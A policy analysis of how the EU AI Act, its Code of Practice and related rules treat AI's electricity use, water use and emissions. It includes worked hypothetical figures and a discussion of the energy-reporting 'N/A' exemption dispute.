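# AI's energy use and emissions in the EU AI Act, NIST guidance, voluntary initiatives and environmental law

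## What is AI's environmental footprint, and when does a rule cover it?

The environmental footprint of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the electricity, water and minerals used to build and run AI systems, and the greenhouse gases, heat, pollution and discarded equipment that result. Most of this footprint arises in chip factories, power stations and data centres, which are buildings full of servers that store data and run computations. AI relies mainly on accelerators, chips that do many calculations in parallel. The most familiar kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU).

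Two of the best-known texts on governing AI, the European Union's AI Act and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), deal mainly with safety, rights and trustworthiness. Environmental law is much older, and its drafters had power stations, factories and buildings in mind. Whether any of these covers AI's environmental footprint depends a good deal on which part of the footprint is in question.

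### The parts of the footprint

Training is the computation that produces a model, and inference is the computation each time somebody uses it. A training run is one very large job, while each inference is small but happens billions of times. *The environmental impact of ICT* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) cites a 2022 article by Facebook's AI researchers that split the power used for the company's machine learning into 10% for experiments, 20% for training and 70% for inference. On those figures, a rule about training alone would miss most of the electricity, though the split varies a lot with the application, and Facebook's included recommendation systems as well as language models.

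The two stages can also trade off against each other. *Engineering Responsible AI* (2025), a British report by the National Engineering Policy Centre, gives the example of a system of several AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in many steps. Together the agents may take less to train than one large language model, but the total can still go up if they constantly query one another.

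Operational emissions come from the electricity used to run the machines. Embodied emissions come from making the chips, servers and buildings. For information technology as a whole, including phones and networks, Rottenberg and colleagues report a 2021 estimate that about 30% of emissions are embodied and 70% come from use. That ratio may not hold for AI, whose accelerators run under much heavier loads than a phone.

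AI's water use includes the water that many data centres evaporate for cooling, as well as the water used by power stations and chip factories. Withdrawal is all the water a site takes in, and consumption is the part it does not return. Rottenberg and colleagues estimate that data centres worldwide withdrew about 5,500 billion litres in 2023 and consumed about 560 billion, so reported figures can differ tenfold depending on which measure they use. A litre of water matters far more in a drought-stricken district than beside a full river, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the climate equally wherever it is emitted.

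AI equipment also uses critical materials and creates solid waste between its production and the end of its life, according to the National Engineering Policy Centre. But most studies focus on greenhouse gases and on how equipment is made and used, because companies disclose little about the rest of the life cycle.

### How much electricity, and how much of it is AI

The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, an April 2026 analysis by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. The agency then projected 950 TWh for 2030, around 3% of global electricity demand. By November it projected roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The November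 figure is from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, which is based on the policies governments have stated.

The 485 TWh figure overstates AI's consumption because it includes data centres' other work, such as streaming video, hosting social media and running ordinary business software. Nobody knows exactly how much of the total is AI. Rottenberg and colleagues explain that published estimates vary widely because AI tasks are increasingly hard to separate from other computing, operators release little data by type of work, and researchers define AI differently. The nearest thing to a direct measure is the IEA's tracking of AI-focused data centres. Their consumption grew by 50% in 2025, and the agency expects it to triple between 2025 and 2030.

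The agency expects data centres' carbon dioxide emissions to grow by 70% by 2030, as reported by Kitson (2026) in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. If electricity use doubles over the same period, average emissions per kilowatt-hour must fall somewhat. Energy sources differ widely by region. On the same projections, by 2030 natural gas will supply about 60% of the electricity for data centres in the United States, coal will supply nearly half of the electricity for AI data centres in China, and renewables will meet about 70% of data centres' needs in the EU.

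### From energy to emissions

The step from electricity to operational emissions is a multiplication:

emissions = computing energy × PUE × carbon intensity of the grid

Computing energy is the energy that servers and their chips use. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. A PUE of 1.15 means that cooling, power conversion and other overheads add 15% to the energy used for computing. Carbon intensity is the greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour, measured in grams of CO2 equivalent. This unit expresses other gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with a comparable warming effect.

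Take a hypothetical training run. A developer runs 20,000 accelerators at 1.2 kilowatts each, day and night, for 90 days. That is 24 megawatts for 2,160 hours, or 51,840 megawatt-hours (MWh). At a PUE of 1.15 the data centre uses about 59,600 MWh. The developer has not yet chosen a site:

| Carbon intensity of the grid | Electricity used | Operational emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 g/kWh | 59,600 MWh | about 3,000 tonnes of CO2 |
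| 400 g/kWh | 59,600 MWh | about 23,800 tonnes of CO2 |

The model, chips and energy use are the same in both rows, but the emissions differ by a factor of eight, so estimating the climate impact requires knowing the location as well as the energy use. Rottenberg and colleagues cite an outside estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, used 7,200 MWh. The hypothetical run's 59,600 MWh is about eight times as much.

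The same effect appears in real models. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, and BLOOM, an open model, are almost the same size, at 175 and 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). According to the table that Rottenberg and colleagues reproduce, GPT-3 used 1,287 MWh on a grid emitting 429 g/kWh, which caused 552 tonnes of emissions. BLOOM used 433 MWh on a grid emitting 57 g/kWh, which caused 30 tonnes. GPT-3 therefore used about three times as much electricity but caused about eighteen times the emissions.

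The energy figures for GPT-3 and BLOOM in this comparison do not measure the same thing. Multiplying GPT-3's 1,287 MWh by 429 g/kWh gives 552 tonnes without applying a PUE, so its energy figure evidently already includes the data centre's overhead. The same calculation for BLOOM gives 25 tonnes, which rises to 30 only after applying its PUE of 1.2. With overhead included for both, the ratio of their electricity use is closer to two and a half. Rottenberg and colleagues warn readers to compare such numbers carefully because researchers have no standard method for producing them.

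### What to count: Google's figure for a prompt

Google's measurements of its own servers show this problem most clearly. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives two estimates of the electricity Google used in May 2025 to answer a median text prompt in its Gemini assistant. The narrow estimate follows earlier benchmark studies and counts only the active accelerators in the most efficient tenth of data centres. The wide estimate covers the whole fleet and adds the ordinary processors and memory that serve the accelerators, the machines kept idle in case demand jumps, and the data centres' overhead.

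| Watt-hours per median text prompt | Narrow count | Wide count |
|---|---|---|
| Active accelerators | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Processors and memory | not counted | 0.06 |
| Idle machines | not counted | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other overhead | not counted | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.10 | 0.24 |

Both totals are correct, although one is 2.4 times the other. Both are also small, since a 100-watt television uses 0.24 watt-hours in just under nine seconds.

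The wide count also excludes training, networks outside Google's control and the user's own phone or computer. The water figure, 0.26 millilitres per prompt, covers cooling at the data centre but not the water that power stations use. The median barely reflects the small share of prompts that use a disproportionate amount of energy. Elsworth and colleagues argue that a mean would vary with these outliers and misrepresent a typical user. The median is a fair way to describe a typical prompt but a poor basis for estimating Google's total, which depends on the outliers.

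For emissions, the choice of accounting method matters even more than the choice of what equipment to include. The published figure of 0.03 grams of CO2 equivalent per prompt is market-based, meaning that Google takes credit for the clean electricity it buys. On that basis, its electricity had an emissions factor of 94 g/kWh in 2024. The location-based factor, which reflects the grids where the data centres are, was 345 g/kWh. At 345 g/kWh, the electricity for one prompt causes about 0.08 grams of emissions. Adding the 0.01 grams that the study allows for hardware brings the total to about 0.09 grams, three times the published figure. Market-based accounting rewards companies for contracting clean power, but critics cited by Rottenberg and colleagues object that a company can buy certificates to offset emissions that still occur where and when its servers run. If a law requires a figure for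 "emissions" without specifying the method, the company can choose which one to use.

Other companies' disclosures are harder to use. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said an average ChatGPT prompt uses 0.34 watt-hours, but he did not explain what the number included. A month later the French company Mistral reported 1.14 grams of CO2 equivalent and 45 millilitres of water for a 400-token answer (a token is a word or part of one). Mistral worked with the French environment agency to produce these figures through a life-cycle assessment, a method that aims to follow a product from raw materials to disposal. They are about 38 times Google's figure for emissions and 170 times its figure for water. The gap must reflect differences in both efficiency and accounting methods, but the published figures are not enough to tell how much each contributes.

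These numbers also go out of date quickly. Elsworth and colleagues report that Google's energy use per median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but adds that video generation, reasoning and agentic tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query. Total consumption has kept rising despite the efficiency gains. Under a rule that demands efficiency per task, 2025 would have counted as a year of substantial progress, even though AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity than the year before.

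### Law, guidance and standards

Binding law creates duties that authorities or courts can enforce, with fines or orders if necessary. Voluntary guidance recommends practices that an organisation may ignore, unless a contract or a later law makes them mandatory. Standards are technical documents that specify how to measure or do something. One example is the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, whose market-based method Google followed. Standards are also normally voluntary, but a law can give them legal effect. In the EU, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding legal requirement once the standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal.

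Whom a rule binds matters as much as how strict it is, because a strict duty on one party may not affect the others that contribute to AI's footprint. The developer decides the model's size and training time. The data-centre operator knows the facility's power usage effectiveness (PUE) and water use, which is why the EU's reporting duties for data centres fall on operators. The utility burns the gas to generate electricity, and a chip manufacturer, often on another continent, causes much of the embodied emissions.

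### Five levels of coverage

Rules that touch AI's footprint range from a passing mention to a charge per tonne, and it helps to grade them on one scale. The scale has five levels, which the hypothetical training run can illustrate:

1. The rule names the impact. Its text mentions energy use or emissions as a concern, and the developer has to do nothing about it.
2. The rule requires a record for authorities. The developer works out its 59,600 MWh and gives the figure to a regulator, on request or routinely. The public does not see it.
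3. The rule requires publication. Customers, researchers and the data centre's neighbours can read the figure and compare it with others.
4. The rule requires reduction. The developer must bring the impact down, for instance with more efficient software or a cleaner site, but faces no fixed ceiling.
5. The rule sets a limit or a price. At an invented charge of €100 a tonne, the run would cost somebody about €300,000 on the cleaner grid and €2.4 million on the dirtier one.

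A rule has a separate level for each impact, because the same law may require publication of electricity use and a confidential record of water use while requiring nothing on hardware waste. A higher level does not necessarily include all the lower ones. For example, a government can tax emissions and keep each company's figures secret. The scale measures how much a rule calls for, not whether anyone can enforce it, so a voluntary pledge to halve emissions is at level 4 even though it is not binding.

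Levels 2 to 5 all depend on measurement. Under a duty to publish "energy per prompt" that didn't define the term, Google could have complied by reporting either 0.10 or 0.24 watt-hours. Official work on a common measurement method therefore directly affects how useful such a duty is.

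## What must AI model providers record about energy under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act contains one firm duty on energy use. Anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must keep a file on it that includes a figure for energy. A general-purpose AI model can do a wide range of tasks, as a large language model can. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025 and applies whether the model was trained inside or outside the EU.

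The duty falls on the model's provider, usually its developer, and not on the cloud company that rents out the servers, the data centre operator or the businesses that use the finished model. This can make energy use harder to record, because the provider often does not own the electricity meter.

### What the law requires

Article 53(1)(a) requires providers to draw up technical documentation of the model and keep it up to date, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page. Providers must give it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Annex XI lists the minimum contents.

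Most of that list concerns other matters, such as the model's intended tasks, its licence and its training data. Two items bear on energy, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, an unofficial copy of the text:

- Point 2(d) covers "the computational resources used to train the model", for example the number of floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), along with the training time and other relevant details.
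- Point 2(e) covers the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model".

Under a sentence after the list, a provider that does not know the energy consumption may base its figure on the computing resources used. In practice, it can multiply the number of chips by the hours they ran and the power each one draws. This makes the duty easy to meet and removes most excuses for leaving the figure out, because a provider that knows which chips it used, and for how long, can nearly always produce some estimate.

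The annex qualifies these requirements with the words "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". The provider of a small model can presumably keep less detailed records, but the annex sets no thresholds and no method for measuring energy. The Commission has the power to set a method and was still consulting on one in spring 2026. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, explains in *Energy and resource efficiency* that the detailed documentation requirements remain undefined because the European standards bodies have not yet delivered the relevant standards.

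Annex XI does not cover greenhouse gas emissions, water use, the location of the data centre or the manufacture of the hardware. *AI, Climate, and Transparency* (Alder, Ebert and colleagues, 2024) criticises the omission of water in particular. A separate EU law requires most data centres in the EU to report their water use, but it does not separate out AI's share or cover computing done outside the EU. Providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models, must document more about testing and system architecture, but not about energy.

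### Who can see the file

The energy record is at level 2 on the five-level scale because authorities can ask for it but the public cannot. Article 53 puts the record under the Act's confidentiality rules, which protect trade secrets. The same article makes providers publish a summary of the content they used for training, which matters to copyright holders. So legislators considered publication and required it for training data but not for energy.

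Article 53(1)(b) entitles companies that build products on a model to a separate set of information, with minimum contents listed in *Annex XII*. Alder and colleagues point out that the Act does not expressly entitle these companies to energy consumption data. So a bank choosing between two language models for its customer service cannot use the Act to find out which took more electricity to train.

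The usual argument for secrecy is that rivals could estimate how much computation went into a model if they knew how much electricity the training run used and roughly which chips it used. Alder and colleagues reply that trade secrets are no obstacle if providers publish only aggregate figures for their servers. Aggregate figures would still give rivals a rough idea of the scale of training. But outsiders already make such estimates, including one of 7,200 MWh for GPT-4, so secrecy gives providers only limited protection.

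Even authorities receive a provider's energy documentation only on request. The law firm White & Case, in its 2025 alert *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act*, reads the Act as allowing the AI Office to demand this documentation without prior notice. The EU's voluntary code for model providers is more restrained. Under Oliver and Bommasani's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, each request will state its legal basis and purpose and cover only items "strictly necessary" for the authority's tasks at that time. National authorities must go through the AI Office. The Act sets no limit on a model's energy use, so it is not obvious which task would make an energy figure strictly necessary, other than checking that the provider has one.

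### Open-source, adapted and older models

Article 53(2) exempts providers of open-source models from the energy record if the licence lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider publishes the model's parameters and information on its architecture and use. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. White & Case note that energy consumption is one of the factors that can lead to that classification, so the open models that took the most energy to train are the most likely to lose the exemption.

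Alder and colleagues want to abolish the exemption for open models, because they see no convincing reason to excuse a provider from climate reporting just because other parts of the model are public. Their objection is strongest for training, since a model's published parameters give almost no information about how much electricity its training used, and nobody can reconstruct that later without the developer's help. The exemption does less harm for inference, because anyone with suitable hardware can run an open model and measure the electricity.

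A company that fine-tunes someone else's model (trains it further for a particular purpose) may become the provider of the modified version. Alder and colleagues worried that even a tiny adjustment might bring the full set of duties. Under the Code of Practice, a signatory in this position has to document only its own modification, so small firms don't have to account for a training run they had nothing to do with. As a result, the energy records for a much-adapted model may be spread across several confidential files.

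Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*. White & Case expected this to encourage companies to launch models before August 2025. Developers replace models so quickly that many of these models will probably have left the market before the deadline to document them.

### Does the duty cover inference?

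Point 2(e) refers to the energy consumption "of the model", and people disagree about whether that includes the energy used to run it. The answer greatly affects how much energy providers must record. In the Facebook figures from 2022, inference took 70% of the power for machine learning and training took 20%.

Alder and colleagues read the duty as covering training only, and Annex XI gives this reading some support. Point 2 opens by mentioning "the process for the development" of the model, and the energy item is in the list that follows. The fallback refers to computing resources "used", which echoes the item on resources used for training. The timing also supports this reading, because a provider must have the file ready when the model goes on sale, before customers have used it much.

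The wording also provides a strong argument that point 2(e) covers energy used for inference as well as training. Point 2(d) is limited to resources used "to train the model", but point 2(e), the next line, omits that limit, which the drafters could have repeated if they wanted only training energy. The opening of point 2 also requires a description of the model itself as well as its development, and the first item in the list concerns what other companies need to build the model into their systems, which matters only after training. The provider must keep the file up to date, so it could add inference figures as they accumulate.

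Alder and colleagues think point 2(e) leaves out inference, but they propose covering it through another requirement. Providers must describe the "technical means" needed to integrate the model, and Annex XI gives infrastructure as an example. The paper argues that this description should include hardware requirements, which business customers could use to estimate the energy needed to run the model. The researchers call this interpretation novel and admit that courts, agencies and companies may not adopt it.

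The proposal fits the text well enough, since "infrastructure" can easily include chips. The Code of Practice, published the following year, has a field for required hardware that providers fill in for business customers. But a list of chips is not an energy figure, and the customer would still have to find out how many requests each chip can handle. Many companies also sell access to a model through an application programming interface (API), where the customer sends requests to a model running on somebody else's servers. In that case the provider may enter "N/A" for hardware. The proposal therefore helps least with models that run in the provider's own data centres, where the provider is best able to measure the electricity.

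A footnote in the Code's documentation form counts energy used in both training and inference as the "energy consumption of the model". For inference, however, the form covers only the amount of computation, on the ground that energy use depends on more than the model itself. Google's measurements support this. Of the 0.24 watt-hours used for a median Gemini prompt, about 0.04 went to idle machines and data-centre overhead, which depend on how Google runs its data centres.

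The energy used in training also depends on the chips and the building, yet the Code still requires a figure for it in megawatt-hours. A better reason for treating inference differently is that a provider may not know how other companies run its model, though this does not apply to a provider that runs the model itself.

On balance, the text favours including inference. The Commission's consultation on measuring AI's energy use also suggests this, since it covered inference as well as training, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. But neither a consultation nor a footnote in a voluntary code is binding, and the Court of Justice of the EU would have the final say. A ruling that inference counts would still leave open how to report it. A provider can report one total for training once it ends, but inference continues for as long as people use the model,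 and Annex XI does not specify whether the figure should be per query, per year or for the model's whole life.

### The energy fields in the Code of Practice

Providers do not have to sign the Code of Practice, but signing makes it easier to demonstrate compliance. Article 53(4) lets signatories rely on the Code until a harmonised standard exists, while other providers must satisfy the Commission by other adequate means. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The Code's Model Documentation Form is therefore the best guide to what the files contain. Oliver and Bommasani, who led the group that drafted this part, describe the form as a single place for the information the Act requires.

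In the form's short energy section, the provider enters the measured or estimated energy used for training, in megawatt-hours, to at least two significant figures. It also describes how it arrived at the number, for which about a hundred words are enough. For inference, the provider picks a task, such as generating 100,000 tokens, and records how many floating-point operations it takes and what hardware was used for the test. Another section covers the time and computation used for training. The energy fields are marked for the AI Office and national authorities, but not for business customers.

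Signatories must keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. The Code also encourages them to consider publishing some of the documentation, which is the closest it comes to level 3. A company that considers publishing and decides against it still complies.

### The "N/A" exemption and Lagodinsky's complaint

The form also contains an exemption that Annex XI does not. A provider may enter "N/A" if it cannot estimate its training energy because a compute or hardware supplier has not given it critical information. The provider should then disclose what type of information it lacks.

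Developers often rent their computing, and the cloud company has the power readings and the figures for the building's energy overheads. A developer that rents a cloud company's in-house chips may not know how much power each chip draws. The Act does not require the cloud company to share this information with the developer.

Even so, the exemption is hard to reconcile with the Act, which lets providers estimate unknown energy use from the computing resources. The estimate can use the number of days of work done by each type of chip, which the provider must report to the AI Office on the same form. For the hypothetical training run, 1.8 million accelerator-days at 1.2 kilowatts per chip give the servers' 51,840 MWh, without any data from the data centre. If the developer doesn't know the actual power draw, it can use the chip maker's figure for peak power, as Alder and colleagues recommend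 for estimates. The result will usually be somewhat too high, but far more informative than "N/A". Only a developer that cannot find a rated power figure for its chips has a good case for the exemption.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who had followed the Act through the legislative process, objected soon after the final Code came out. On 29 July 2025 he wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of digital policy. *EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported his argument that the exemption was a last-minute loophole that defied the legal text. He urged the Commission to fix it when assessing whether the Code was adequate.

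Three days later, the Commission published its assessment that the Code met the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. The exemption remained in the Code. In October, Lagodinsky complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions but cannot overrule them. He argued that the exemption violated binding law and made the transparency duty unenforceable, according to Bertuzzi (2025), *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*.

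According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, the Commission's reply to him dealt more with its powers than with energy. It said it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate, not amend it. The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*). She asked the Commission to address the energy complaint itself and to explain why it thought it could not assess individual parts of the Code. She also asked how it would decide whether to formally approve the Code, which would give the Code general validity across the EU.

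The Commission's point about amending the Code is reasonable, since outside experts drafted it. Its claim that it can judge the Code only as a whole is weaker. Article 56, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the AI Office and a board of national representatives to assess whether a code covers "the obligations provided for in Articles 53 and 55". That seems to require checking each obligation, including the one to record energy use.

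When Anjinho closed the inquiry on 8 October 2026, she encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026). Her encouragement does not change the form.

The duty is still legally enforceable, although Lagodinsky says otherwise. A voluntary code cannot amend the Act, and the Code itself says that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The AI Office could reject an "N/A" and insist on an estimate. Punishing the provider would be harder, because the Commission can impose a fine only for an intentional or negligent breach. A company that had filled in the form as instructed, after the Commission had called the Code adequate, would have a good defence.

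### Enforcement since August 2026

For its first year, the duty had no real means of enforcement, because the Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose models did not take effect until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now request documents and information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, and in serious cases restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market.

Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a provider for breaching the Act, which would include having no energy record. It can also fine a provider that ignores a formal request for information or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Act requires a truthful record but does not make high energy use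 an offence, even if a provider uses ten times as much electricity as its rivals.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted thirteen days before the powers took effect, sets out how the Commission investigates and fines providers. The Commission may use its investigative powers before it opens formal proceedings. To impose a fine, it must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written response. The provider can see the evidence against it, but business secrets in the case file stay confidential. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

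The regulation also sets out what access the Commission may require when it evaluates a model, including access to the infrastructure that hosts it. In principle, this could let an expert measure the electricity used for inference, which would provide better evidence than the form does.

The European Commission is unlikely to use its formal powers over a missing energy figure. Before August, it said that it would still try technical discussions with providers first and use those powers only if discussions were not enough. Its account of the discussions up to then covered systemic risks and mentioned no request for energy records. That is weak evidence about what the AI Office has done since, because any record it obtained would be confidential and providers do not have to announce requests. Google's published energy figure for a median prompt and Mistral's figures for emissions and water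 were voluntary disclosures, since the duty to keep a record did not require either company to publish anything.

### What the file on the hypothetical run would contain

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical training run signs the Code and sells the finished model in the EU. Suppose also that each accelerator averaged 400 trillion useful operations a second, an invented but plausible rate. If the authorities ask for the relevant parts of the form, they will see this:

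| Item | Shown to the AI Office | Shown to national authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 90 days; 1.8 million accelerator-days | 1–3 months |
| Computation for training | 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations | about 10²⁵ operations |
| Energy for training | 52,000 or 60,000 MWh | 52,000 or 60,000 MWh |
| Inference | operations needed for a chosen task | operations needed for a chosen task |

The form does not specify whether the energy row should include cooling and other overheads, so a developer could defend a figure with or without them if it explained its method. Alder and colleagues would have developers report the servers' energy use and the building's power usage effectiveness separately, so that readers could tell an efficient model from an efficient building. The form also does not specify whether failed runs and early experiments count as training.

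The AI Office could not work out the emissions from this file, because neither the Act nor the form requires the developer to name the grid, and emissions differ eightfold between the cleaner grid and the dirtier one. The file would also lack figures for the water used for cooling and the emissions from making 20,000 accelerators.

The AI Office also could not work out how much electricity the model uses once it is on sale. It would know how many operations a sample task takes, but not how much energy the servers use per operation or how many tasks customers run. If this developer's electricity use followed Facebook's split, training would account for 59,600 MWh of a total of about 298,000 MWh, experiments for about 30,000 MWh and inference for about 209,000 MWh. The file would then give an energy figure only for training, which is a fifth of the total.

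## Do the AI Act's ethics and safety provisions reach environmental harm?

The requirement to record energy use is a small part of the AI Act. Most of the Act deals with high-risk AI systems, meaning those used for listed sensitive purposes or in regulated products, and with the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models. Several of the provisions on these systems and models mention the environment. They can cover some of the environmental damage an AI system causes by malfunctioning, but they require almost nobody to record or reduce the damage from powering it.

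### Aims without duties

Environmental protection is one of the Act's stated purposes. According to the European Commission's *Article 1* page, the Act is meant to ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and the fundamental rights in the EU's Charter, "including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection". Article 1 is binding text, so a court can use it to interpret an unclear duty elsewhere in the Act. But it imposes no duties on companies, and no authority can fine anyone for breaching it.

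Recital 27 has even less force. Recitals are the numbered explanations in a law's preamble, before its articles. This one refers to seven ethical principles that an expert group wrote for the Commission in 2019, including "societal and environmental well-being", which means developing and using AI in a sustainable and environmentally friendly way. The recital itself describes the principles as non-binding, and the Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a law's preamble has no binding force and cannot justify departing from the law's provisions. Both texts are at level 1 on the five-level scale because they name the impact but require nothing.

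Recital 27 does connect the principles to the voluntary codes of conduct under Article 95. The AI Office and the member states must facilitate codes on several subjects, including "assessing and minimising the impact of AI systems on environmental sustainability", as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. This includes energy-efficient programming and the efficient design, training and use of AI. The codes can cover any AI system, however low its risk, and need clear objectives and indicators. The Bundesnetzagentur notes that a single company can write its own.

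A code that committed its signatories to minimising their impact would be at level 4. But no company has to write or join one, and Article 95 sets no penalty for a signatory that ignores its own code. The article places obligations only on public bodies, which must help with drawing up the codes.

### What a system does and what it consumes

Suppose an AI system that controls the valves at a sewage works opens the wrong one and pollutes a river. That damage comes from what the system does, not from the electricity it uses. The servers that run the system also cause emissions continuously, even when it operates the valves correctly.

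Legislators modelled much of the AI Act on product-safety law, which suits harms that involve a fault, a victim and a product to correct. Emissions from AI's electricity use, however, arise in normal operation, and no single query does noticeable damage.

An AI system can also harm the environment by working as intended. Ebert, Alder and colleagues (2024), in *AI, Climate, and Regulation*, criticise the Act for leaving out the emissions that AI applications make possible, for example in oil and gas exploration. They cite a press investigation into Microsoft's efforts to sell ExxonMobil AI for that purpose. The extra oil could easily do more harm than the electricity used for the software, but the Act does not require anyone to estimate either.

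### The duties on high-risk systems

Annex III lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including hiring, credit, policing and migration. Legislators chose them because a wrong or unfair decision can badly hurt people, and electricity use plays no part in the classification. One area covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Recital 55 gives the example of fire-alarm controls in a cloud computing centre. AI that controls those alarms may therefore be high-risk when the AI using most of the centre's electricity is not.

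This limits what any energy duty on high-risk systems could achieve. A hypothetical recruitment system that screens a million job applications a year, with ten prompts each, would use 2.4 MWh at Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours for a median prompt. On a grid emitting 400 g/kWh, its emissions would be about one tonne of CO2 a year. Long applications might need ten times the energy, raising emissions to about ten tonnes. The hypothetical training run would cause about 23,800 tonnes on the same grid. A popular app that makes videos for fun could use far more electricity than the recruitment system without being high-risk.

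Article 9 contains the strongest duty on providers of high-risk systems. They must identify foreseeable risks, reduce them as far as technically feasible through design, test the system, and continue until the remaining risk is acceptable. If this duty applied to emissions, it would be at level 4. But the version on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026, refers to risks "to health, safety or fundamental rights", without listing the environment.

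The risks must also arise when somebody uses the system for its intended purpose. Ebert and colleagues conclude that Article 9 leaves out the development phase, including the electricity used for training. Providers must use data they collect after sale to evaluate "other risks possibly arising", which might include environmental risks, but the requirement to adopt measures covers only the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

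Article 11 requires technical documentation for each high-risk system, and the European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what it must contain. The provider must record the computing resources used to develop, train, test and validate the system, and describe the hardware on which it will run. Unlike the documentation for general-purpose models, this documentation does not have to include energy use. An authority could try to estimate energy use from the computing resources, but Annex IV does not specify a unit for them. If the provider gives only a number of arithmetic operations, the authority has to guess how efficiently the chips performed them.

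Article 27 requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using them. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Article 27* page lists what the assessment must contain, including the groups of people likely to be affected and the specific risks of harm to them. Pollution of a river therefore counts only if the user can connect it to a group of people. Article 27 also exempts AI in critical infrastructure, such as water, gas and electricity supply, where environmental accidents seem most likely.

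### Serious incidents

The Act's operative text mentions environmental harm most clearly in its definition of a serious incident. Article 3(49), on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines this as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of several outcomes, including "serious harm to property or the environment". Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report such an incident, normally within 15 days, and then to investigate and correct the problem.

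The polluted river could qualify. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) repeats the definition. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the draft refers to existing EU directives for environmental harm, and these are aimed at irreversible or long-lasting damage to ecosystems. A spill that left a river without fish for a decade would probably meet that test, but a brief discharge that the river soon diluted probably would not.

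Ordinary electricity use almost certainly falls outside the duty to report incidents and malfunctions. A server that draws power as designed is not malfunctioning, and "incident" would be an odd word for a year of normal operation. The duty also starts only when the provider establishes a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and nobody can trace particular damage to the climate to a single AI system, such as one company's recruitment software.

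Under Article 55(1)(c), providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must separately report serious incidents to the AI Office. Freshfields, another law firm, points out that the draft guidance does not cover this duty. The duty already applies, but the rules for high-risk systems do not yet, so it is currently the only incident-reporting duty in the Act that could bring environmental damage to an authority's attention.

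### Systemic risk

Article 55(1)(b) also requires these providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Unlike Article 9, it covers risks from a model's development as well as from its use, so it does not automatically exclude the electricity used in training. The hypothetical run's 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations exceed the 10²⁵ threshold for the Act's presumption, so its developer would fall under these rules unless it could rebut that presumption.

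Article 3(65) defines systemic risk partly by its possible harm to people's health, security and rights or to "the society as a whole". Climate change affects society as a whole, but the risk must also be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Electricity use doesn't meet this harder condition, because a badly designed model with modest abilities can use as much power as an excellent one, and so can a steelworks. Electricity is an input to these capabilities rather than a risk specific to them, even though the two go together in practice because developers currently obtain the capabilities through enormous amounts of computing.

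The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice takes a similar view. Signatories must always assess four systemic risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

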